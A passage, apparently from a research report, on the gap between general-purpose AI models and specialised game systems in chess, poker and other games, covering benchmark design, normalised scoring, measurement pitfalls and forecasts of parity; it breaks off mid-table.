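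GPT-6 Astra came first, but it won only about 19 of its 270 games (7%) against the three best human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The one-hour limit accounts for part of the gap. But the games used only three maps and one of StarCraft's three factions, and McPheeters notes that real bot tournaments are much harder.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra began playing them early in the hour, while its own bot was still losing. The weakest models rarely or never played them. Nine models are too few to prove that practice caused the difference, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37% while practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Still, the pattern fits the evidence from chess that good testing matters as much as good ideas.

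In LLM Skirmish (2026), an earlier benchmark, models also wrote programs to fight real-time battles and could revise them over five rounds. The programs fought only one another, so the results do not measure the gap between them and specialised bots.

### Three rules for declaring parity

Whether general-purpose models have reached parity at chess depends on what they may use:

| Rule | Best evidence | Verdict on chess |
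|---|---|---|
| No tools: the model chooses every move by its own reasoning | Gemini 4 Carbon, about expert level | far from parity, 40 to 50 years behind |
| Own code only: the model may use programs it wrote, but no existing engine, chess library or game network | Onyx 2.0, estimated at about 3390 | above the best humans but below Stockfish, perhaps ten years behind |
| Any tool | a chatbot that repeats Stockfish's moves | parity as soon as the chatbot can call Stockfish |

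The any-tool rule suits someone who just wants good chess advice from a chatbot. It is useless as a measure of progress, because the time to parity with any new engine would be the time it took to connect the model to that engine.

The no-tools rule comes closest to measuring how well the model itself plays chess, but it needs a condition about training. If Google built a network like Leela into Gemini, the combined model could play very well without calling a tool. Its strength would still come from a part made for chess, so it should not count as a general-purpose model reaching parity.

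The ten-year figure under the own-code rule is rough. Stockfish 7, from 2016, was at least 400 points weaker than Stockfish 17.1, which is rated 3653, so it would be rated about 3250 or lower. Onyx 2.0 would therefore match the top programs of 2016 or a little later. The estimate mixes different rating lists and relies on Hogarth's own measurements.

It also depends on how much human help the rule allows. Hogarth ran the training and chose which changes to keep, so a strict rule would exclude Onyx. The best evidence would then be the engine rated about 2095, which plays about as well as the best general-purpose models do without tools. The coding agents that built that engine date from early 2026, and nobody has yet published a comparable test in which a newer model runs the whole process alone, including the self-play training.

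## What the size and timing of the gap show about generality

General-purpose models are 40 to 50 years behind specialised systems at chess and perhaps eight years behind at poker, and they were briefly ahead at Slay the Spire 2. People have drawn four conclusions from gaps like these.

| Reading of the gap | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models cannot plan or keep a stable picture of a changing situation | They fail at any long task that needs either, whatever their training |
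| Nobody trained them for the game | Training on a game closes most of the gap |
| Specialists will always lead, so breadth is the wrong goal | Learning more tasks costs strength, and the best player of each game remains a specialist |
| General methods win in the end | The gap shrinks as computing power grows |

Training explains most of the gap in chess, but not why general-purpose models need so much of it. A person can learn an unfamiliar game from its rulebook and improve within a few attempts, which these models could hardly do until the autumn of 2026.

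### Whether the models can plan

*ChessBench* recorded illegal moves by frontier models and concluded that they lack an adequate internal picture of the board. The organiser of the informal tournament in which GPT-5 lost to a beginner at 9 × 9 Go made the related argument that language models have become much better at shallow thinking (memory plus simple calculation) but hardly any better at the deep thinking that discovers new strategies. Chess is good evidence for this view because nobody can memorise every position or calculate to the end of the game. A model that has absorbed a library of chess books and still plays badly must lack something that books don't supply.

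By late 2026 the evidence suggested that general-purpose models could do at least some planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first attempt at a chess move is legal 99.7% of the time. GPT-6 Astra has won at NetHack, where one fatal mistake ends a game of at least 10,000 steps.

Astra also builds working models of games it has never seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes its play on small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In one game, it noted the lengths of the moving parts, the position of each control and the order in which to change things.

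How well Astra retained such a picture depended on the harness. Astra's best score was 62.7% with a harness that passed on only the notes it kept, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns.

Better memory alone would not fix Astra's chess, though. ChessBenchLLM's harness already gives a model its reasoning from earlier turns, yet Astra's rating there corresponds to only about 1763 on the FIDE scale. These results better fit a weaker version of the claim, that general-purpose models can plan and track a position, but less reliably than chess requires.

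### Whether anyone trained them for the game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) attributes models' weak play at an obscure board game to their training. Focused training would plausibly improve their play, so AI companies have probably not made it a priority.

The evidence for this explanation is strong for chess. Transformers trained on chess alone play very well, so the type of network is not the obstacle. LoGos became far better at choosing Go moves after its developers retrained it, and it was still good at mathematics. Chess strength also rises and falls between chatbot generations in a way that general ability does not. For example, it dropped after GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

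"Nobody trained them" here means that little of their training rewarded good moves, not that they had never met chess.

The obvious reply is that, if this explanation is right, the models are not general. A general system should cope with tasks its developers did not prepare it for, and one that needs separate training for every game is a collection of specialised systems in a single network. Epoch AI interprets its result as evidence that models are still fairly limited by the range of their training material.

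The reply has merit, but people need training too. No one becomes a chess master just by reading the rules and a few books. The relevant question is how much practice a player needs, which a rating at a single game does not measure.

### Major theorems and mediocre chess

A single model can be far better at mathematics than at chess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of research-grade problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The same model would lose to a good club player at chess.

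Proving theorems takes long chains of reasoning, so the contrast counts against the idea that these models cannot plan. The Riemann hypothesis is a weak example because an expert guided Claude for months. OpenAI's results from single prompts are better evidence.

Part of the explanation is that mathematicians can check a proof before they publish it, while a chess player gets no such warning before making a bad move. Suppose a task has 40 steps and a model gets each one right 89% of the time, which is how often Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake in the test by Bhaskar and colleagues. If nothing corrects its errors, its chance of getting all 40 steps right is 0.89^40, or about 1%. If a checker such as Lean immediately rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, it needs an average of 40/0.89, or about 45, attempts in total to complete the task.

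This sum exaggerates the advantage, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof, so a model still has to find the idea behind the proof.

Mathematics and chess also differ in whether the model may use tools. A mathematician may let a model write and run programs and still credit it with the resulting proof, while most chess ratings come from games in which the model has no tools. The contrast is much smaller if a model may use code it wrote, since the engines Claude wrote under Hogarth's direction would beat any human.

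People show the same contrast, which makes it less surprising. A brilliant mathematician who has played little chess will lose to a schoolchild who competes every weekend. AI companies have put great effort into training models on mathematics, where they can check answers automatically. They could check chess moves just as easily, so the difference in results probably reflects the companies' priorities more than the subjects themselves.

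### Whether specialists will always lead

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that generality is the wrong goal. They say humans mistake their own abilities for general ones because they cannot see their blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest human chess player ever. They argue that he is bad at chess by any objective measure, because a programmer can without much difficulty write a program that plays far better.

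Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

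The mathematical argument for specialisation rests on the "no free lunch" theorem of 1997, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern. The games people play have much in common, such as the value of looking ahead, so the theorem does not show how much strength a model loses by learning several of them.

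They also argue from limited resources, but this argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of training to divide equally among ten games.

| Share of learning that carries over to other games | Useful training per game | A specialist with the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Half | 550 | 1,000 |
| Nine tenths | 910 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, each game gets its own 100 units and half the benefit of the 900 spent on the other games. The specialist is ahead in every row, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. But budgets are seldom equal, and a company that spends a thousand times as much on a general-purpose model as a hobbyist spends on a chess engine could in principle overcome the disadvantage.

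Breadth made several systems weaker players, including Gato at Atari games and Student of Games at Go. In every game that programmers have studied for a long time, the strongest player is still a specialised system.

Breadth is still a worthwhile goal. Stockfish is useful only for chess, while a general-purpose model can write a strong chess engine and also help with a tax return. Goldfeder and colleagues also want more than programs like Stockfish. They propose judging a system by how quickly it learns new tasks and how many it can learn, with the aim of exceeding humans at everything important.

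### Whether general methods win in the end

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for the opposite view in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that methods that use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess and Go were among his main examples.

Developments since then have mostly supported this, including Stockfish's switch from a handmade evaluation function to a neural network. But Stockfish is still a specialised system. Sutton's argument is about general methods, which a specialised system can use as well as a chatbot can, so the argument does not imply that chatbots will overtake chess engines. Sutton has been sceptical of language models, which he describes as mimicking people, and wants machines that learn from their own experience.

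Others might extend the lesson to general-purpose models because they use more computing power than anything else. The trend partly supports this. In the year to November 2026, the best chess rating of a general-purpose model rose by 280 points, more than three times Stockfish's annual gain in the years after 2016. The models' losses at poker have also fallen sharply. However, progress at chess has slowed since February, and the gap could shrink without ever closing.

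Slay the Spire 2 is harder to reconcile with the extended version, because AlphaDefect overtook GPT-6 Astra with very little computing power, and its lead over earlier bots probably came from better design. Sutton could reply that careful design often wins for a while and that the game is less than a year old.

### Whether there is one strategic ability

If skill at all games came from a single strategic ability, the models that are best at chess should also tend to be best at poker. This can be tested simply because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran ten of the same models in both games in Game Arena. Spearman's rank correlation between the chess and poker rankings is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

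| Model | Chess rating | Chess rank | Poker result | Poker rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1 | −15.2 | 8 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 2 | +5.5 | 6 | 16 |
| o3 | 1009 | 3 | +29.7 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 4 | +46.6 | 1 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 5 | +27.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | 6 | −19.2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 7 | −94.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 8 | +17.6 | 4 | 16 |
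| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 9 | +12.8 | 5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 10 | −10.1 | 7 | 9 |

The squared differences, d², add up to 138. With *n* = 10 models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 828/990 ≈ 0.16

Among these models, a high rank in chess did little to predict a model's rank in poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strength is not consistent across games. The rankings were not random, though. In Werewolf, their third game, the two Gemini models again took the top two places, and GPT-5 mini was at the bottom, as in poker.

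The correlation of 0.16 is far too uncertain to rule out a common ability. The 95% confidence interval for ten models runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. Even that interval is too narrow, because the ten models come from only five companies and models from the same company tend to have similar results. Without the two Gemini models, the correlation would be 0.62.

The poker ranks also depend on the opponents. Gemini 3 Pro finished five places below Grok 4 in Game Arena but lost at half Grok 4's rate against GTO Wizard AI. If those two models swapped places in the poker column, the correlation would rise to 0.41.

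The choice of models also affects the result, because all ten were among the leading models of early 2026 and a narrow range of ability tends to hide a correlation. In basketball, for example, height matters a great deal in the general population but much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Adding older models such as GPT-4, which plays both games very badly, would probably raise the correlation considerably. The result is therefore compatible with a shared ability that separates weak models from strong ones, plus differences in training that determine the order among the strong ones.

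### Learning a new game

A rating measures skill, which a developer can raise with more training. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues quote this definition, which accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise to the new tasks.

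Chollet's definition leads to a different conclusion about Carlsen. AlphaZero plays better, but it needed far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime, so Carlsen learned much more from each game. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Chollet only for calling human intelligence "general", and their own measure, speed of adaptation, is close to his.

The most direct test is therefore to give people and models a game that neither knows. The tournament that included 9 × 9 Go did this on a small scale. Its organiser paired three familiar games with three invented ones, including a variant of chess with new pieces. The human players were friends and relatives, most of them beginners. Each player played one game against each of the five others, scoring a point for a win and half a point for a draw.

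| Familiar game | GPT-5 | Humans | Invented counterpart | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 | 5 | Fantastical Chess | 4 | 4.5 |
| Go (9 × 9) | 4 | 5 | Shove | 5 | 4 |
| Four in a row | 5 | 4 | Hugs and Kisses | 5 | 1 |

The organiser expected the models to do worse at the invented games, where memorised strategy could not help them, but GPT-5 did no worse. This fits the view that models and people play about equally well when neither has practised. However, one game per pair is very little evidence, and a single game shows a player's initial skill but not how fast it learns.

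ARC Prize's test comes closer to measuring learning, because the player has to work out the rules by acting. About 500 members of the public played the games first. For each level, ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games the models could solve.

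By this measure, Astra learns simple new games more efficiently than people do. But the number of actions doesn't measure how much thinking goes into each one, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

Improving over repeated games seems harder for the models. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yingying Guo and colleagues in which 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Most students shifted from choosing whatever gained most immediately to looking ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on game-specific measures. Four AI agents designed to improve themselves made only brief, intermittent gains. Guo and colleagues wrote that the agents reflected on their play but failed to turn those reflections into lasting changes in behaviour.

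### Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI built a larger test of the same ability. Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The test covers the first five days of a campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours and offer 21 objectives. Models receive the rulebook, play many times and may keep notes. Only the last playthroughs count, so a model can experiment in the earlier ones.

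In July 2026 Epoch AI found that the models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. They scored far below an expert's 20 objectives.

One was tactical. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty.

| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
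| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models kept chasing objectives without first dealing with the threats around them, and they made the same mistake in later playthroughs.

The models also experimented too little. Players choose their deck before they start, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 types of deck even by a coarse count, but every model used a single type for at least half of its practice. When Epoch AI gave the models advice from an experienced player, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

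GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's reports. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* notes that the best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI still banned the card in September because it let players avoid most of the skills the benchmark was meant to measure.

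By October, leading models showed signs of learning without the trick. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models completed two or three more. By early December, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were also improving substantially over ten playthroughs. According to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, their improvement was close to that of people.

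The comparison with people is only approximate, because thirteen people completed Epoch AI's human study and their learning was calculated differently from the models'. For a model, Epoch AI compared a full run with a separate run of two playthroughs in which the model had to score immediately. For a person, it compared the last two playthroughs with the first two, which did not count towards the score. If people tried less hard in those first two, the calculation would exaggerate how much they learned, although Epoch AI saw no sign that they did.

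The models also learn differently from AlphaZero, whose network changed with every batch of games. A model's weights stay the same during this test, so it can keep what it learns only in its notes or in a summary of its earlier work. Generality Labs, a company that Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, found in July that models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions uncorrected. Epoch AI says that more capable models have since taken better notes.

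The July result therefore reflected the models of the time, not a permanent limit of language models. Developers may have trained the newer models on similar tasks, and if so, training could supply the missing skill. Nobody has shown that the same kind of learning would make a model good at chess. Game Arena's chess harness could not show this, because it discards a model's reasoning after every move.

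### How fast machines cross the human range

In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) of AI Impacts estimates that machines took about four decades to get from beginner level to that of the best humans in chess, and about two in backgammon. Grace describes similarly gradual progress in Go and poker, and infers that general AI may also take some time to get from barely competent to expert. If a general system is a collection of skills that each improve slowly, the system as a whole will not improve much faster than they do.

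Grace also gives reasons why general AI might be different. Each doubling of computing power added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, while a very rough calculation from human brain sizes suggests 300 points per doubling. A rise from 1200 to 2800 would take 27 to 53 doublings at the first rate and five or six at the second. The brain figure rests on several weak correlations, so it shows only that faster progress is conceivable.

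Slow progress can also end abruptly. In January 2015 Grace wrote that Go programs were getting close to the best humans but were not yet as good. Fourteen months later, AlphaGo, which used a new method, beat Lee Sedol. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that the time programs took to cross the range of human performance varied widely. In limit poker, where the rules fix the size of bets, programs took 18 years to go from better than average to superhuman. In a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, programs took two years to go from average human accuracy to half the human error rate.

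Since 2023, general-purpose models have crossed part of the human range in chess, improving by about as much as specialised systems did in a decade. In the original Slay the Spire, the rise that Mantell and Stewart reported took six months, but it was at the easiest setting.

The faster pace does not necessarily mean that the models are more intelligent than the old programs. Programmers in the 1960s had to discover how to make a machine play chess well, whereas a modern language model is trained on centuries of chess writing and millions of recorded games, many of them played by engines.

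A reader of Grace's article raised a deeper problem, which is that the gap between a beginner and Carlsen comes largely from practice. The time machines took to cross it may therefore show how hard it is to match a lifetime of training at one game. Measuring how quickly general ability is growing would require comparing successive models with the same amount of game-specific training, ideally none. Invented games, unlike chess, come close to meeting that condition.

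Measuring the gap in years has a similar flaw, because the result depends on when people began writing specialised programs for a game. A model can be decades behind at chess, but none can yet be more than nine months behind at Slay the Spire 2, which went on sale in March 2026.

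## Using games below superhuman level to track progress

A score between two fixed points is better than a gap in years for tracking models from month to month. The upper point must be above the level of the best current model, because a test that all the strong models pass cannot be used to identify the strongest. The lower point is needed to interpret the score, since 40% is a good result if random guessing would earn 3% but a poor one if it would earn 35%.

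Superhuman opponents are usually too strong to be useful for tracking progress. General-purpose models would have scored close to zero against full-strength Stockfish in both 2022 and 2026, even though they went from barely finishing a game to playing at about expert level in between. A test can also be too easy. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at Slay the Spire's easiest setting, so only the harder settings can show whether its successors are better.

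### Fixed tests, ladders and matches between models

A fixed test gives every model the same positions, which makes scores from different years easy to compare. It also takes fewer requests to the model, since a puzzle usually needs one and a full game needs dozens. But scores can't go above 100%, and once the positions are public they may end up in a model's training data.

A ladder is a set of bots of rising strength, like the 13 opponents in StarSkirmish. Its owner can add a stronger bot at the top without discarding earlier results. But the bots need to be fairly close together in strength. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the weakest anchor is rated 400 and the next 1628, and 46 combinations of model and reasoning setting fall between them. A model in the middle, at 1014, has an expected score of 97% against the lower bot and 3% against the upper one. Games against either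 bot give little information about its strength, so its rating depends mainly on games against other models. Models are also getting close to the top of this ladder, where Eubos is only 114 points above Gemini 4 Carbon.

Matches between models stay difficult as the models improve, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presents Game Arena as an "ever-evolving benchmark". But such matches don't measure absolute strength. Suppose three models are rated 0, 300 and 500. If their successors a year later are each 200 points stronger but play only one another, their ratings will again be 0, 300 and 500.

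To detect the improvement, the organisers must keep some old models in the pool or add opponents that do not change. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played their models against several fixed levels of Stockfish and estimated each model's rating from the ratings of the levels above and below it. They warn that the estimates are less reliable for models weaker than the lowest level or stronger than the highest.

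### Computing a normalised score

Any of the three kinds of test can track progress if the tester follows the same procedure each time:

1. Fix the harness, including the retries, the token budget and the tools, and use it for every model.
2. Choose a lower reference, or baseline, such as a player that moves at random, and an upper reference, such as a strong human or one particular version of a program.
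3. Test each model and compute its normalised score.
4. Plot the scores by the date each model came out, not the date of the test.
5. Once a model passes the upper reference, choose a stronger one and recalculate the earlier models' scores.

The formula for the third step is

normalised score = (score − baseline)/(reference − baseline)

The normalised score is 0 for a model level with the baseline and 1 for a model level with the reference. In poker, the baseline could be a player who folds every hand, which loses 64.6 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, and the reference could be breaking even against that program. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, so it would score (−13.2 + 64.6)/64.6, or 0.80. GPT-4 lost 136.2 and would score −1.11.

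The harness comes first because changing it can affect ratings more than years of progress do. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first on the LLM Chess leaderboard with a rating of 1532, 21 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. On the Lichess Classical list, where models do not receive the legal moves, GPT-5.5 is more than 1,600 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. A graph that mixed the two lists would show large rises and falls in playing strength that had not happened.

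Normalised scores from different games are not comparable, because the references differ. If the baseline for Slay the Spire 2 is 0% and the reference is the best humans' 95%, Astra's 35% becomes 0.37. A normalised poker score twice as high would not mean that general-purpose models are twice as good at poker. Normalised scores also depend on the unit. If we treat the two Lichess rating scales as one, Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is 0.71 of the way from the random player's to that of Leela without search, yet it would score only about 1% against Leela.

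### A worked example: Chess Puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a fixed test of 100 positions that appear in no other source. Epoch AI does not think chess matters much in itself, but values the test as a cheap measure of planning and spatial reasoning. A program generated the positions in four steps:

1. It played the first six moves for each side at random.
2. Stockfish, set to a randomly chosen strength, played the rest of the game.
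3. Full-strength Stockfish looked through the finished game for positions where a single move was best and the player had missed it.
4. A filter removed positions where the best move took an undefended piece, or took a piece with a less valuable one.

About one game in five produced a usable puzzle. A model receives the position in FEN and submits the starting and ending squares of its move. Only the best move earns credit. A player choosing at random among 35 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time, which can serve as the baseline.

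For the upper reference, Epoch AI had five people attempt 20 puzzles each without an engine. One puzzle did not count for the fourth player, who had accidentally seen the solution.

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 minutes |
| 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | not reported |
| 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 minutes |
| 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 minutes |
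| 2000 (online) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 minutes |

With the top two players' 75% as the reference, the formula becomes (score − 3)/72. The scores in this table come from Epoch AI's model pages *GPT-5.2*, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, *Claude Opus 4.5* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

| Model | Released | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 10% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 48% | 0.63 |
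| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 14% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 48% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 60% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 51% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 45% | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 35% | 0.44 |
| Best score of any model by early December 2026 | – | 83% | 1.11 |

When Epoch AI published the test on 10 December 2025, the best frontier model had scored less than 40%. The best score is now 83%, but part of this apparent doubling in a year is not progress. GPT-5 Pro was already two months old in December 2025 and now has 48%, so either Epoch AI had not yet tested it or a later change to the test raised its score. GPT-5.2 Pro, released a day after the test, has 60%, so the like-for-like gain since then is about 23 percentage points.

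A normalised score of 1.11 suggests that the best model has passed strong human players, but the human reference is very uncertain because it rests on a result of 15 out of 20 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from roughly 51% to 91%, so the best model's normalised score could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1.67, even before allowing for uncertainty in the model's own score of 83%.

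Choosing the top two of five players after the test favours lucky ones, so their scores may overstate their skill. Five equally good players would produce scores this spread out about one time in fifteen, and the player rated 2265 did worse than the one rated 2035. But the players also had harder puzzles, judging by the models' scores, which were 5.4 points lower on average on that sample than on the full set. If the same is true of people, the two best players would have scored about 80% on the full set, and the best model's normalised score would be 1.03. It is fairest to describe that model as about level with two strong amateurs.

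A more precise reference would cost little. About 290 answers from players of similar strength would narrow its margin of error to five points either way. At two minutes a puzzle, that is less than ten hours of play, which would cost about $740 at the rate ARC Prize paid its human testers ($115 for a 90-minute session).

### Ways the measurement can go wrong

In October 2026 Generality Labs audited Chess Puzzles and approved it, but found that several versions of Claude often used up their token budgets without submitting a move. The test counted these puzzles as wrong. If a model runs out of tokens on 30% of the puzzles and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 42%. That score depends on both its chess skill and its tendency to reason at length. The auditors recommended reporting such failures separately.

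Epoch AI released a second version that month. The new harness prompts a model to continue if its answer is cut off at its output limit. If the model uses up its budget of a million tokens, the harness prompts it to move immediately at the lowest reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still score only 14% and 21%, so token limits were probably not the main reason for their low scores.

The new version also corrected a problem with the records. Runs with the same version number had used different token budgets and different language models to read the answers. Epoch AI reran every model it could and stopped showing the old scores, because the two versions are not exactly comparable. It could not determine which version of Stockfish had made the puzzles, so a new batch might differ slightly from the first.

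Scores on Epoch AI's Earthborne Rangers test are also hard to compare before and after September, when an overpowered card was banned. Epoch AI reports the better of a model's two scored playthroughs. If a model is equally likely to complete 10 or 14 objectives, its average is 12, but the better of two attempts averages 13. A human reference has to follow the same rule, or the model in this example gains a one-objective advantage.

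An upper reference can also change. Stockfish gained about 80 rating points a year after 2016, so a model that improved at that rate would appear to make no progress if testers always compared it with the latest version. They need to use the same version, with a fixed search limit, for every result on the graph.

Training aimed at the test is harder to detect. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by 24 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed this model after the test's format became public. The company could have trained it on similar puzzles without using the actual ones. Anthropic has not explained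 the gain, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it would carry over to other unfamiliar games.

One defence is secrecy. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) resembles Chess Puzzles but uses a variant of a well-known game that Epoch AI does not name. Its results suggest that some of the differences between models in chess are specific to chess:

| Model | Chess Puzzles | Mystery Game Puzzles |
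|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 25% |
| Best score of any model | 83% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 is far ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at chess but level with it at the secret game. But the best scores have risen on both tests, so training on chess puzzles cannot be the only reason for the improvement. A company could also, in principle, find the secret test's positions among the requests its own model receives. The best score on the secret test is already 95%, five months after its release, so the test can measure little further progress.

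A model can climb a ladder of opponents by exploiting their habits instead of playing better overall. An attacker beat KataGo with one trick despite being weaker than amateurs, and GTO Wizard AI does not adjust its play to exploit a predictable player. A chess bot that always gives the same reply would be even easier to exploit, since a model allowed to keep notes could win once and then replay the same moves. Using random openings and several bots of different design makes this much harder.

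### Forecasts of parity

Few people have published dated forecasts of when general-purpose models will reach a given level at a particular game. The closest example in chess is *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, a page from the LLM Chess project written when models could not beat a player that moved at random. It suggested that the test might prove as hard to beat as the ARC challenge, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Neither test stayed hard for long. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1532 on LLM Chess, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first set of ARC puzzles and 90.4% on the second.

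Statements about what models cannot do have become outdated just as quickly. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart presented Earthborne Rangers as a board game that AI could not master, but by December that description looked dated.

Epoch AI has made a precise forecast of general ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Using data from 1 September 2026, it fitted a straight line to the scores of the best reasoning models, which had risen by 14 points a year. The line gave 165.3 for 3 September, and GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

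The line gave 168.8 for 3 December, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. The best score is now 173, which is inside the interval but about four points above the line, or three to four months ahead of it. Some of that lead comes from the scale. Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so new results can shift the scores of models that have not changed. GPT-5.2's score, for example, rose from 153.3 to 155 over the autumn.

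Even an accurate forecast of the index would not predict chess performance well. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all have an index of 155 or 156, but their scores on Chess Puzzles range from 21% to 51%. In full games, Astra has a lower rating than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its index is about ten points higher.

Even the index has not risen at a constant rate. The best models before reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, and their trend line was at roughly 136 in February 2025. Extended to September 2026, it would have reached about 145, 21 points below Astra's score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up to April 2024, around when AI companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

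Percentages create a further problem, because they cannot rise above 100. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* instead assumes that the score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. When *a* is 1 and ability rises by one unit at a time, the score might go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A straight line through the first two scores would reach 50% more than five steps after the second, although the actual score takes only two. A line through 27% and 50% would pass 100% within three steps of the 50% score.

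On Chess Puzzles, the best score rose from 60% to 83% in the year after GPT-5.2 Pro came out. If it continued to rise in a straight line, it would reach 100% in the autumn of 2027. On the S-shaped curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each year. The odds rose from 1.5:1 to about 4.9:1 that year, and the same growth again would bring them to 15.9:1, or a score of 94%, in December 2027.

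Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was much less steady. Both scores from the spring were under 1% and gave no reason to expect a rapid rise. Extending a line through the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 would have predicted about 43% for early September, when Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's own harness. Astra scored far higher on OpenAI's harness.

Chess ratings have no upper limit, so they avoid the problem with percentages. But a straight line still depends heavily on which models it connects. Suppose parity means reaching Leela's rating of 2987 without search, and again treat the two Lichess scales as one.

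| Period used for the line | Gain | Projected date of parity |
|---|---|---|
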